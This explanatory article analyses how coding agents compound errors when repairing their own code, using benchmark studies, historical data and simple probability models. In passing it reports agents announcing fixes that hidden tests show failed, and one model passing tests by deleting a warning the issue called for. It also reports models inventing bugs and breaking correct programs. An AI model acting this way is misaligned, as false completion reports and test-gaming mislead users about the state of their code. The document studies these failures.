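# How coding agents compound errors when they repair their own mistakes

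## What happens when a coding agent corrects its own work

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop until it declares a task done. Some of its edits are wrong, and the usual remedy is to let the same agent correct them. But the correction can also be wrong. It may leave the first mistake in place, or fix it and break something that used to work. If the agent then makes another mistake while fixing the new problem, a job that should take a few exchanges takes many, and the code can end up worse than it was after the first attempt.

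Most of the evidence on this comes from software engineering, because automated tests can show after each change what works and what has broken.

### One repair cycle

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a crash. The harness, a program around the model, sends the model the request and a list of tools it may use. The model replies with a tool call, such as a command to open a file, and the harness runs the command and adds the output to the conversation. One such action and its result make up a step. After a few steps of reading, the agent writes a patch, which is a set of edits to existing code. It then runs some tests, and one fails. The harness returns the failure as text that identifies the test, the line and the error. The model reads this along with the rest of the conversation and edits the code again. This second edit is a repair round, which is one attempt by the agent to correct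 its own work. There may be several repair rounds before the tests pass or the agent gives up.

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (January 2026) explains that the company's coding agent repeats its loop until the model stops calling tools and writes a message to the user. That message ends the turn, which consists of one user message and everything the agent does in reply. This stopping rule doesn't require the code to be correct, so if the agent writes that it has fixed a crash, the turn ends even if the crash remains. A user who still sees the crash has to report it, which starts another turn in the same session, with the same conversation and files.

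### How hidden tests grade a patch

Researchers check an agent's closing message with tests that the agent never sees. Many use *SWE-bench*, a benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from the history of 12 popular Python projects. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after each human fix, and kept only tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix.

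OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which presents a 500-task subset of SWE-bench screened by professional developers, explains that each task has two sets of hidden tests. Target tests (FAIL_TO_PASS) fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Regression tests (PASS_TO_PASS) pass both before and after the human fix. They catch regressions, in which behaviour that worked before a change fails after it. The median task has 51 regression tests. The grading program restores the original code, applies the agent's patch and runs both sets. The patch succeeds only if every test passes.

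This all-or-nothing rule discards information that matters here. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and an attempt that yields no valid patch all receive the same mark. The grading program records which regression tests broke, but Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) note in *TDAD* that the public rankings leave this out.

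The tests have faults too. By February 2026 the best score on the 500-task subset had reached 80.9%, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of the tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. All the frontier models that OpenAI examined could also reproduce some of the original fixes or task texts from memory. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken. Some had tests too weak to reject incomplete fixes. Hidden tests can therefore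 fail a correct patch or pass an incomplete one. Comparing two patches on the same task is safer, especially when they differ on tests of old behaviour.

Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FC-SWE*, give just such a comparison, on a task labelled django-14493. Django is a framework for building websites. One of its components rewrites the references among a site's stylesheets, scripts and images, in repeated passes, until a pass changes nothing. A user set the permitted number of passes to zero and the program crashed, as Bertheau, in *ManifestStaticFilesStorage crashes with max_post_process_passes = 0*, reported. The ticket carries the flag "easy pickings". The code, part of which appears in a later Django ticket, works roughly like this:

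```
for each permitted pass:
    substitutions = False
    process the files; set substitutions to True if anything changed
    if substitutions is False: stop
if substitutions is True: report that the passes ran out
```

With zero passes, the loop never runs, so the `substitutions` flag is never set and the last line fails when it tries to read it. The obvious fix is to set the flag before the loop.

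Liufu and colleagues ran two versions of a small open model on this task, one of them trained to recover from its own failed patches. On the first attempt, both versions set the flag before the loop. One moved the existing line there, so the flag no longer reset to False at the start of each pass. The other added a new line before the loop and kept the old one inside it. Both patches passed the single target test, but moving the line caused 30 regression-test failures, while the other patch caused none.

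The paper does not explain the mechanism, but the loop suggests that without the reset, the flag stays True once any pass has changed a file, so the loop never stops early. Django then reports that it has exceeded the maximum number of passes, even on a site whose files settled after the first one. The patch therefore fixes a crash at one unusual setting but breaks ordinary runs. Both patches would pass a test of the reported crash, so an agent that ran only that test could not tell them apart. Liufu and colleagues chose the case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

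### Faulty fixes before language models

Human programmers have long had the same problem. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Frederick Brooks put the chance that fixing a defect introduces another at 20 to 50 percent, and called the result two steps forward and one step back. His explanation fits the Django case closely. A defect that appears as a local failure often has effects across the whole system, and a repair made with minimum effort deals with the local, obvious part. The person making the repair is also usually not the person who wrote the code. Brooks concluded that programmers should in theory rerun every earlier test after every fix, and that in practice they have to come close to this, which is expensive. He also cited a study by Lehman and Belady of successive releases of a large operating system, in which a growing share of the effort went into flaws introduced by earlier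 fixes, and wrote that fixing eventually stops making progress.

Brooks gave no data for his range, but Yin, Yuan and colleagues measured something close to it in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011). They sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system, and found that at least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and had affected users. These rates overlap the bottom of Brooks's range, and the true rates may be higher because the figures are lower bounds. For concurrency bugs, where the outcome depends on the timing of processes that run at once, the figure was 39%. Developers who had never worked on the files involved wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes. A coding agent is usually in the same position at the start of a session, which makes the comparison suggestive but not conclusive.

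One faulty fix can also lead to another. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, linked 1,579 regressions to the changes that caused and fixed them. In one case, a change meant to handle faulty firmware made some Intel graphics chipsets crash. The fix for the crash stopped the system from detecting the size of a memory table on another chipset, and the fix for that introduced a third bug. The sequence took 290 days, during which the main developer of the graphics driver pleaded to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix". On average, a bug in such a sequence took about 2.4 times as long to fix as an isolated one.

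### Outside evidence and rereading

The Linux developers eventually got a bug report from someone who had run the software and seen it fail. A coding agent can correct its work using similar evidence, such as a failing test, an error message or a user's complaint. It can also reread its work and decide that something looks wrong. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) call correction by rereading alone "intrinsic self-correction" and distinguish it from correction with feedback from people, tools or other models.

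The tests mainly used reasoning questions. A model answered, reviewed its answer, and then answered again using the review, for up to two rounds. On a sample of 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two, a net loss of 13 correct answers. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell much further on multiple-choice common-sense questions, from 75.8% to 38.1% in a single round. Many of the wrong options looked relevant, and the request to review seems to have pushed the model towards them.

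Earlier studies had reported that self-correction helped. Huang and colleagues traced some of those gains to the experimenters' use of the answer key to stop the loop as soon as an answer was right. When Huang's team did the same, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%. The key gave the model no hint about how to solve anything and only protected correct answers from further revision. Each repair round has a repair rate (the chance that it turns incorrect work into correct work) and a damage rate (the chance that it turns correct work into incorrect work). Stopping on the key reduces the damage rate to zero. This helps a lot when a model starts with 191 right answers and 9 wrong ones, because far more answers can be damaged than repaired.

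Code differs from these problems because an agent can run it. But outside evidence helps only if the agent uses it, and Liufu and colleagues show both outcomes on one task from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. When a user added a certain kind of array to a table, the library automatically wrapped it in a special type. The issue discussed ending this, after first warning users. The first patches from both versions of the model failed the two target tests, with output that pointed to warnings. The experimenters restored the files and showed each version its failed patch and the test output. One version submitted the same patch again and failed again. The other passed by removing its warning, even though the issue had discussed warning users. A failing test is evidence of what the test requires, which may differ from what the user wants.

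A user's complaint is even weaker evidence. It may describe a real fault or only express doubt, and *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that challenging a model's answers lowers its performance. An agent can try to reproduce a complaint like "This still crashes when I set the value to zero", but "Are you sure?" gives it nothing to test. If it edits working code in response, it is again relying on rereading.

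Since 2023, researchers have trained models specifically to revise their own work, with and without feedback, and coding agents now routinely run tests. The results of Huang and colleagues are therefore no longer enough to establish what current agents can do.

### Where a mistake persists

A mistake can survive a repair round in the files, in the conversation, or in a false belief that the work is finished.

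A bad edit stays in the files until somebody changes it back, and everything the agent writes afterwards has to work with it. If the faulty Django patch had been merged, the next request involving that component would have started from code with 30 broken tests, and the agent might well have taken the broken behaviour for the intended one.

The conversation holds the agent's earlier edits, its explanations of them and its wrong guesses about the cause, and the model rereads all of this before each new step. Restoring the files does not remove it. To separate the effect of this history from that of the changed files, Liufu and colleagues reset the files after each failure and varied what the model saw of the failed attempt. The version trained for recovery solved 15.7% of the tasks it had first failed when it saw only the failed patch, and 17.0% when it saw no trace of the failure. Over some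 870 failures, that is a difference of about eleven tasks, which is too small to support a conclusion. Adding the test output to the patch raised the rate from 15.7% to 19.0%, so a record of failure can help when it includes evidence of what went wrong.

The false belief begins when the agent's closing message says the crash is fixed. The user accepts the report, and neither has a reason to look again. A silent miss is a request that the agent reports as done although its hidden tests fail. Restoring the files or starting a new conversation will not help at that point, because nobody knows there is anything to undo. The fault is discovered only when a later test or a user runs into it, perhaps several requests later, and by then other code may depend on it.

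## Calculating whether a series of repairs will settle or grow

The number of repairs needed after someone finds a fault depends on a few rates, and simple arithmetic with those rates shows whether the series of repairs will settle or grow. The rates in the worked examples are invented unless the text names a source.

### An agent that never recovers

Suppose an agent gets each step right with the same probability p, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The agent then completes a task of t steps with probability p^t. If p = 0.99, it completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only about 37% of the time.

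Setting p^t equal to s and taking logarithms gives t = ln(s)/ln(p), the number of steps an agent can complete with probability s. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls this the horizon length and usually sets s to 0.5. At that setting, the horizon length is 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 steps for p = 0.999. If a user wants the task to succeed 80% of the time, the horizon length for p = 0.99 is only 22 steps.

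When the per-step accuracy p is close to 1, the task length that an agent completes half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles that length. Sinha and colleagues see this as a reason for optimism. An improvement in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible in a test of single steps, but it makes it feasible to complete tasks ten times as long.

### LeCun's argument and the reply to it

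The same formula is better known from the argument that language models cannot produce long, correct outputs. The argument's best-known advocate, the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun, applied the formula to tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. In an interview (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Lex Fridman Podcast), he argued that every token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable answers. If these errors are independent, which he called "a very strong assumption", the chance that the answer is still reasonable falls exponentially with its length.

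*Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* quotes a version of the argument that adds a reason why the model would not recover from a mistake. Language models learn from text that people wrote, which rarely contains the kind of mistake a model makes. If a model analysing a chess game wrongly writes that the queen was captured, it continues from a position that makes no sense, and further mistakes become more likely. To learn how to recover, it would need an enormous collection of its own mistakes with corrections. Researchers who train systems to imitate experts face the same difficulty.

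One commenter on that essay rejected the argument outright. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attributes the comment to the writer Gwern. A model that reasons in writing can reach a wrong answer, revise it and end with a right one. Its probability of error rises and then falls, which could not happen if every error were permanent. Another commenter accepted this for factual errors but maintained that a long output still drifts away from the text the model learned from. That may be true, but a coding agent's output only needs to be correct, and unusual text can be correct.

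The reply is stronger for a coding agent than for a model that answers from memory, because failed tests and error messages show the agent that something went wrong. Many of its errors also do no lasting harm. A mistyped command usually wastes one step and leaves the files unchanged. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and proposes testing its assumptions by measuring success at different lengths and checking whether p^t or a process with recovery fits better.

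An agent that undoes some of its errors can complete much longer sessions. Suppose it makes an error in 1% of its steps but notices and immediately undoes half of them. Only 0.5% of its steps then do lasting harm, so the session length it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 138. If each recovery takes ten extra steps, the session becomes about 5% longer, so most of the gain remains. If the agent undoes nine errors in ten, it reaches 693 steps, as if it made a tenth as many errors.

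However, the curve keeps its shape. As long as some fixed fraction of errors is permanent, the chance of success still falls towards zero as tasks get longer. LeCun's conclusion fails only if the agent can also recover from an error later.

### Repair and damage in repeated rounds

Suppose the agent revises its code in rounds, with a repair rate a and a damage rate b that stay constant. The code is always either correct or incorrect, and what happens next depends only on its current state. This is a two-state Markov chain.

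Imagine many programs going through the process at once, and let x be the share that is correct. In one round, a fraction b of the correct programs break and a fraction a of the incorrect ones get fixed:

```
new share = x − b·x + a·(1 − x)
```

The share stops changing when the gains equal the losses, so that a(1 − x) = bx. Solving for x gives the long-run share, L = a/(a + b). Subtracting L from both sides of the equation shows that each round multiplies the distance from L by (1 − a − b). After n rounds, starting from a share x₀, the result is:

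```
share after n rounds = L + (1 − a − b)^n · (x₀ − L)
```

A single round changes the share of correct code by (a + b)(L − x), so another round helps only when the current share, x, is below L = a/(a + b). *MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result, with the letters a and b swapped, and uses it to decide which questions a model should answer once without revising.

Suppose an agent starts with 1,000 patches, of which 900 are correct, and that a = 0.3 and b = 0.05. One round repairs 30 of the 100 incorrect patches and breaks 45 of the 900 correct ones, which leaves 885 correct, or 88.5%. The long-run share is 0.3/0.35, or 85.7%, so further rounds keep lowering the share of correct patches, though by less each time. If only half the patches were correct at the start, repeated rounds by the same agent would raise the share toward the same 85.7%.

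| Rounds | Starting at 90% correct | Starting at 50% correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 88.5% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 70.6% |
| 5 | 86.2% | 81.6% |
| Long run | 85.7% | 85.7% |

This agent is six times as likely to repair an incorrect patch as to damage a correct one, but it still does net harm when 90% of the patches are correct, because correct patches then outnumber incorrect ones nine to one. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) states that the repair rate has to exceed the damage rate multiplied by x/(1 − x), where x is the share of work that is already correct. This multiplier is 3 when 75% of the work is correct and 19 when 95% is. At 95%, even an agent that repairs every fault does net harm if it damages more than about one correct program in 19. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out the same effect in reasoning models, which already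 answer most questions correctly. In the mathematics test by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4's starting accuracy was high enough that the repair rate would have had to be more than 21 times the damage rate for a round of rereading to help.

For one round on a known set of programs, this is only arithmetic and can't be wrong. Predicting later rounds requires the rates to stay constant. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They estimated the rates from a single round of self-correction and used them to predict five rounds, for eight models and eight sets of tasks, one of which consisted of short programming problems. The predicted curves were close to the real ones. Changing the starting accuracy didn't change the final accuracy, as the formula predicts. When the models were given an answer key that prevented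 damage, accuracy rose towards 100%, which is the long-run share when b = 0. But each model saw only its latest answer and, in the main runs, got no outside feedback. A coding agent usually has the whole conversation and can run tests, so the result may not apply to it.

The long-run share of correct programs depends on the ratio of the two rates, and the speed of change depends on their sum. With a = 0.02 and b = 0.005, an agent repairs only one incorrect program in 50 per round, yet 80% of its programs would eventually be correct. It would need about 27 rounds to close half the gap between its starting share and 80%. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) similarly uses many rounds of refinement to get results from a model that has only a small chance of improving its solution in each round.

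Even after the share of correct programs stabilizes, individual programs keep switching between correct and broken. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.05, a correct program stays correct for an average of 20 rounds before the agent breaks it, and then stays broken for about three. Whether the user ends up with working code depends on when the agent stops, so stopping it when a test shows the code is correct helps more than running extra rounds.

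### When fixes bring new faults

The two-state chain treats a program with one fault and a program with twenty as equally incorrect, so counting the faults is a better way to estimate how much work a session will take. Suppose the agent fixes every fault it finds, and each fix introduces m new faults on average, regardless of what happened before. Mathematicians call this a branching process because each fault can lead to several others.

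Let T be the expected number of fixes that one fault leads to. The fault itself needs one fix. That fix leaves m new faults on average, and each of them leads to another T fixes, so:

```
T = 1 + m·T
T = 1/(1 − m)    if m is below 1
```

At m = 0.5, one fault takes two fixes on average. At m = 0.9 it takes ten, so a job that starts with three faults takes an average of 30 fixes when the user might have expected three. A few exchanges can therefore become many even though every fix removes its target and introduces fewer than one new fault on average. The expected number of fixes also rises faster as m approaches 1. It doubles from five to ten per starting fault as m goes from 0.8 to 0.9, and doubles again as m goes from 0.9 to 0.95.

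At m = 1, the expected number of fixes is infinite, though individual sessions may still end. For example, if each fix is equally likely to introduce no new faults or two, every session eventually ends, but a few last so long that the average is infinite. Above m = 1, there is a nonzero chance that the faults never run out.

A failed fix also counts toward m, because it leaves a fault that needs another attempt. If an agent's fixes fail 30% of the time and each attempt introduces 0.2 new faults on average, then m = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The number of failing tests is a poor measure of the number of faults. The 30 regression-test failures in the Django case apparently all came from one misplaced line, so one further fix would probably have cleared them all.

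If a fix has a 20 to 50 percent chance of introducing a defect, as Brooks estimated, and each bad fix adds only one, then each original defect takes an average of 1.25 to 2 fixes. At those rates repairs settle quickly. Brooks expected that fixing would eventually stop making progress. In a branching process, that happens only if m, the average number of new defects per fix, rises to 1 as the code deteriorates.

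The total number of fixes also varies much more between sessions when m is close to 1. It varies because the first fix may introduce more or fewer new faults than usual, and each of those faults may need more or fewer fixes than usual. If v is the variance of the number of new faults per fix, the variance V of the total number of fixes satisfies V = v·T² + m·V. Since T = 1/(1 − m), this gives V = v/(1 − m)³, so the spread grows faster than the mean as m approaches 1.

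For the table below, the number of new faults per fix follows a Poisson distribution. This distribution is the usual choice for counts of independent rare events, and its variance equals its mean.

| New faults per fix (m) | Mean number of fixes | Standard deviation | Sessions needing one fix | Sessions needing more than five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 61% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 45% | 21% |
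| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 41% | 27% |

At m = 0.9, more than half of sessions need at most two fixes, but about 4% need more than 50, which raises the average to ten. Someone who tries the agent a few times will probably see nothing wrong. One very long session is also weak evidence that the agent has got worse, because an agent whose m stays at 0.9 will occasionally produce one.

### Unequal difficulty

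All of these calculations use one average rate, but some steps and faults are much harder than others. Finding the cause of a crash, for example, may be harder than opening the right file, which is usually easy. Arbuzov and colleagues make a similar objection to LeCun's argument, citing measurements in which only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context. They propose that errors come mostly from these tokens. If the number of such tokens grows more slowly than the text, reliability falls more slowly than p^t. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their formula together, so the predicted curves remain a hypothesis.

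Differences between tasks also matter. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have p = 0.999 and the other half have p = 0.981, for an average of 0.99. After 100 steps, 53% of the tasks are still free of errors, most of them the easy ones with p = 0.999. Using the average rate in the formula gives only 37%.

The same sorting can make the repair rate fall even if the agent gets no worse at repairing. Suppose there are 100 faults, and in each round the agent has a 60% chance of fixing any of the 50 easy ones and no chance of fixing the other 50. Its repair rate is 30% in the first round. Most of the easy faults are then gone, so the rate drops to 17% in the second round and 8% in the third. The rate falls because the agent is running out of faults it can fix, so its conversation history need not be the cause.

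Rates averaged over problems of mixed complexity can predict accuracy poorly at any one level of complexity. Reitich tested this with arithmetic problems at five levels, which one model solved with another model's worked solution in view. Rates pooled over all five levels predicted accuracy on a new sample with the same mix to within 0.8 percentage points on average. The same rates were off by an average of 7.1 points when applied to one level at a time. Using separate rates for each level reduced that error to 3.8 points.

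### Rates that change during a session

A model's earlier mistakes may also make new ones more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula. If the error rate starts at q, and each earlier error adds to it in proportion to a coefficient c, the rate at step t is about q(1 + c)^(t−1). With q = 1% and c = 0.02, the rate reaches 7% by step 100. The paper does not fit these parameters to data, and the formula stops being valid once the predicted rate approaches 100%.

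This tendency, known as self-conditioning, does not change p^t, the chance of a run with no errors, because the model has no mistake to repeat before the first error. It matters when an agent continues after a mistake, because it can lower the repair rate or raise m just when the agent needs to recover. Step accuracy can also fall for other reasons, such as the growing length of the conversation, and Sinha and colleagues found evidence of both effects. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) rejects the simple exponential curve for repetitive tasks. It reports that accuracy on these tasks drops suddenly beyond a certain length, and proposes that this happens because errors at different positions affect one another.

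The assumption of constant rates can fail even when the model doesn't see its history. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, repeatedly gave models a program to fix, with no record of earlier rounds. Some runs fell into a cycle in which the model kept adding and removing the same changes, and some of these cycles alternated between correct and incorrect code. The two-state chain would treat each change as random, even though the next edit in a cycle was fully predictable. The rates also differed between programs that started out correct and those that started out incorrect, so they depended on more than the current state.

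### Faults that nobody notices

An agent must notice a fault before it can deliberately repair it. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) therefore splits the repair rate and the damage rate into two probabilities each, for a system that checks scientific claims against reference values. The repair rate is the chance that the system notices a fault times the chance that it then fixes it. The damage rate is the chance that the system suspects a fault in correct work times the chance that it then breaks that work.

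The agent with a = 0.3 and b = 0.05 might notice half of all faults and fix 60% of those, while suspecting 10% of correct programs and breaking half of those. If it fixed every fault it noticed, its repair rate would rise to 0.5 and its long-run share of correct code would rise from 85.7% to 90.9%. Suspecting only 2% of correct programs instead would help more in this example, raising the share from 85.7% to 96.8%.

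Even with this split, the agent gets a new chance to notice each fault in every round. But some faults stay hidden however often the agent looks, perhaps because none of its tests run the affected code. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) counts these blind errors separately from detectable ones because a checker lets them through to the user. If a tenth of programs contain a blind error, repeated checking with the same tests can't bring the share of correct programs above 90%.

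Hidden faults also make a branching process look more stable than it is. Suppose each fix introduces an average of 0.9 new faults, but the agent and its user notice only 0.5 per fix. The session ends after an average of two fixes instead of ten and seems to have gone well. But it leaves an average of 0.8 unnoticed faults in the code that the next request builds on.

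## Measuring how often a repair fixes the code and how often it breaks it

To measure the repair rate and the damage rate, a researcher needs some programs known to be correct and some known to be incorrect. The agent gets one repair round on each program without knowing which kind it has, and hidden tests then show how many incorrect programs it fixed and how many correct ones it broke. To study later rounds, the researcher gives each result back to the agent and runs the hidden tests after every round.

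Suppose the sample has 100 incorrect programs and 100 correct ones. After one round, 30 of the incorrect programs pass and 8 of the correct ones fail, so the number of passing programs rises from 100 to 122. The agent improved this sample, but a/(a + b) is 0.30/0.38, or 79%, so it would do net harm to any collection in which more than 79% of the programs were already correct. That threshold can't be calculated from the total alone. The estimate is also rough at this sample size, since 8 failures in 100 are compatible with a damage rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%. Some tests give different results on unchanged code, which can make programs wrongly appear repaired or broken, so it helps to grade a few programs twice.

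Many published results can't show how often repairs break working code because of how the experimenters measure repair. Agyekum and Santos (*Does Fixing Break Security?*, 2026) point out that earlier work on repairing cloud configurations reported the best score so far, which can't fall even when the latest version is worse. Other experimenters stop the repairs as soon as a program passes, so the model never gets a chance to break a correct one.

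### Two small models working blind

Wang-Lin and colleagues avoided both problems. They took 20 programming-contest problems and 40 C++ programs people had submitted for each, some correct and some incorrect. The typical program had about 40 lines, and each problem had an average of 23 tests. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both small models and much less capable than the leading models of 2026.

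In each round, the model saw only the current program, with no test results or problem description, so it had to infer what the code was supposed to do from code that might be wrong. In one version of the experiment, the model named the most important bug, if it found any, and wrote a single search-and-replace block with lines copied from the program followed by their replacements. In the other version, it wrote out the whole corrected file.

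The table gives the rates per round under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. The last column shows a/(a + b), calculated from those rates.

| Model and edit format | Programs at the start | Repair rate | Damage rate | a/(a + b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, single block | Correct | 6.2% | 29.3% | 17% |
| Gemini, single block | Incorrect | 2.3% | 26.1% | 8% |
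| Gemini, whole file | Correct | 4.0% | 16.5% | 20% |
| Gemini, whole file | Incorrect | 10.1% | 7.3% | 58% |
| Qwen, single block | Correct | 4.1% | 42.4% | 9% |
| Qwen, single block | Incorrect | 0.4% | 44.0% | 1% |
| Qwen, whole file | Correct | 1.6% | 9.9% | 14% |
| Qwen, whole file | Incorrect | 1.9% | 6.3% | 23% |

With single blocks, both models broke correct programs far more often than they repaired incorrect ones. Whole-file edits did less damage in every case, and in one case Gemini's repair rate was higher than its damage rate.

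When a run starts from a correct program, the model itself introduced every fault it later repairs. The 6.2% in the first row is therefore the rate at which Gemini repaired its own faults, and it broke correct programs almost five times as often.

The rates depend on the starting programs, so the last column is not a forecast. For Gemini's whole-file edits, the formula gives 20% from one starting point and 58% from the other. Greedy decoding also gives the same output for the same input, so once the model leaves a correct program unchanged, it will do so in every later round. The formula instead assumes a new risk of damage in each round.

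The rates also depend on which rounds the researcher counts. When Wang-Lin and colleagues added some randomness to the choice of tokens and let the runs continue for up to 100 rounds, Gemini's damage rate for whole-file edits fell from 16.5% to 1.5%. That drop probably overstates any improvement in the model's repairs. Greedy runs ended when a version repeated, but the longer runs could include many rounds in which nothing important changed, and each of those lowers the average.

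### Cycles of imaginary bugs

With single-block edits, many greedy runs never settled on a final version. In one of them, a program had to compute the length of an internet domain name and contained the expression `l - k + 1`. The model wrote that `l - k`, which was not in the file, was wrong and should be `l - k + 1`. It then replaced `l - k + 1` with `l - k`. In the next round it criticised `l - k + 1`, which was no longer in the file, and put it back. Under greedy decoding, these two edits would have alternated forever.

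Cycles were much rarer with whole-file edits than with single-block edits. The single-block prompt also asked for a few sentences of reasoning, which might have caused the difference, so Wang-Lin and colleagues asked for the same reasoning before a whole-file edit. The results suggested that the edit format was the cause. They suggest that a model can keep a program consistent when it rewrites all of it, while a change to one block may require a matching change elsewhere in the next round. They also suggest that the model has learned one standard way to write a given program. It could produce that version in a single rewrite, but if it could change only one block, it would keep finding fault with a different version that also works.

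They also searched Qwen's internal activations for something that controls how readily it edits. They averaged the activations over programs the model rated more than 90% likely to contain a bug, and separately over programs it rated more than 90% likely to be bug-free. The difference between the two averages is a direction that they could add to the activations or subtract from them while the model worked. Subtracting it stopped all editing, so every correct program stayed correct and no incorrect one improved. Adding it made runs slightly longer, but the model then tried to replace lines that weren't in the file, which ended many runs early.

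When the direction was added, Qwen claimed that a correct program printing "Hello, World!" used a deprecated namespace, and when it was subtracted, Qwen accepted a program that misprinted the greeting as "Hello, Word!". The direction comes from the model's own verdicts, so it reflects what the model takes for a bug. Subtracting it lowers both the repair rate and the damage rate, so the long-run share of correct programs rises only if the damage rate falls by a larger factor.

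### Noticing a fault and fixing it

Models can still reject correct code when they have a description of the task. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models a task description and a program and asked whether the program met the description. The models couldn't run the code. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 43 of the 164 correct programs and accepted 4 of the 164 buggy ones. When Jin and Chen also asked it to explain and fix any fault, it rejected 59 correct programs and accepted one buggy one. With GPT-4o, the same change raised the number of correct programs rejected from 43 to 120.

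These numbers matter for repair because asking a model to repair code also asks it to find a fault. In almost half of their explanations for rejecting correct code, the models claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would fail. In another 14%, they relied on a requirement that wasn't in the description. They rarely complained about style or speed. Vague descriptions may explain some rejections, especially on a second set of problems, MBPP, whose descriptions are very brief. Sonnet 4.5 rejected 58.5% of the correct MBPP programs even when asked only for a verdict. However, false alarms rarely damage the work of frontier agents.

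*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) provides evidence that a model can correct errors it doesn't report when asked whether an answer is right. Multiplying how often a model reports faults by how often it fixes the ones it reports can therefore underestimate how often it repairs them. Li gave three older models 500 school mathematics problems and collected their wrong answers. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of these answers as wrong when asked whether they were right, but corrected 29% when asked to check them and correct any errors.

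A product of two probabilities can't be larger than either of them, so the first question can't have measured what happened during correction. The model may have solved the problem again and reached a different answer. GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern, recognising 82% of its wrong answers and correcting 27%. Li tested only wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often correction turns a right answer into a wrong one, and the results for mathematics may not hold for code.

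### Repair with test results

Models do much better when they see why their code failed. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) ran seven models from Meta, Alibaba and Google on HumanEval and on 257 problems from MBPP. After a failed attempt, the model received the problem, its last program and the error message, and it had up to four repair rounds. Every model improved from its first attempt, with gains ranging from 4.9 percentage points (Qwen3 32B) to 17.1 points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) on HumanEval and from 16 to 30 points on MBPP.

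These figures can't fall, because each run stopped as soon as the program passed, and the tests that produced the error messages also graded the result. The measured damage rate is therefore zero by design. The experiment measures only the repair rate and can't detect damage to behaviour that the tests don't cover.

Adding up Arimbur's HumanEval counts for all seven models gives the repair rate in each round:

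| Repair round | Programs still failing | Repaired in this round | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 | 78 | 34% |
| 2 | 151 | 21 | 14% |
| 3 | 130 | 16 | 12% |
| 4 | 114 | 4 | 4% |

After four rounds, 110 of the 229 failures remained. The first two rounds produced between 76% and 95% of each model's total gain. A test on 50 harder contest problems is less informative. Three of the four models solved only one to four more problems through repair. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved eight more, but it had solved none before repair, partly because the problems required an unfamiliar input and output format.

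Adnan and Kuhn (2025) had already described this decline in *The Debugging Decay Index*. They tested 18 models on HumanEval and fitted an exponential curve to the effectiveness of successive attempts. For the median model, effectiveness roughly halves with each attempt, although the curve fits poorly for three models. The curve starts at the share of problems a model solves in its first draft, so part of the early drop reflects the switch from writing programs for all the problems to repairing the ones that went wrong.

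Gains can also shrink because few problems remain unsolved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 94% of the problems in its first draft and the rest within about two attempts, which left Adnan and Kuhn with too few data points to fit a curve. The repair rate also falls as fewer easy faults remain.

But difficulty doesn't explain the whole decline. Adnan and Kuhn reran nine of the models with the same six attempts, but partway through they cleared the conversation and gave the model only the original problem. With a restart, Llama 3.1 8B solved 82% of the problems instead of 73%. Seven of the nine models improved at both restart points tested, and the other two improved at one and solved about one fewer problem at the other. So the models could solve some of the remaining problems, but continuing to repair a failed draft was a poor way to do it.

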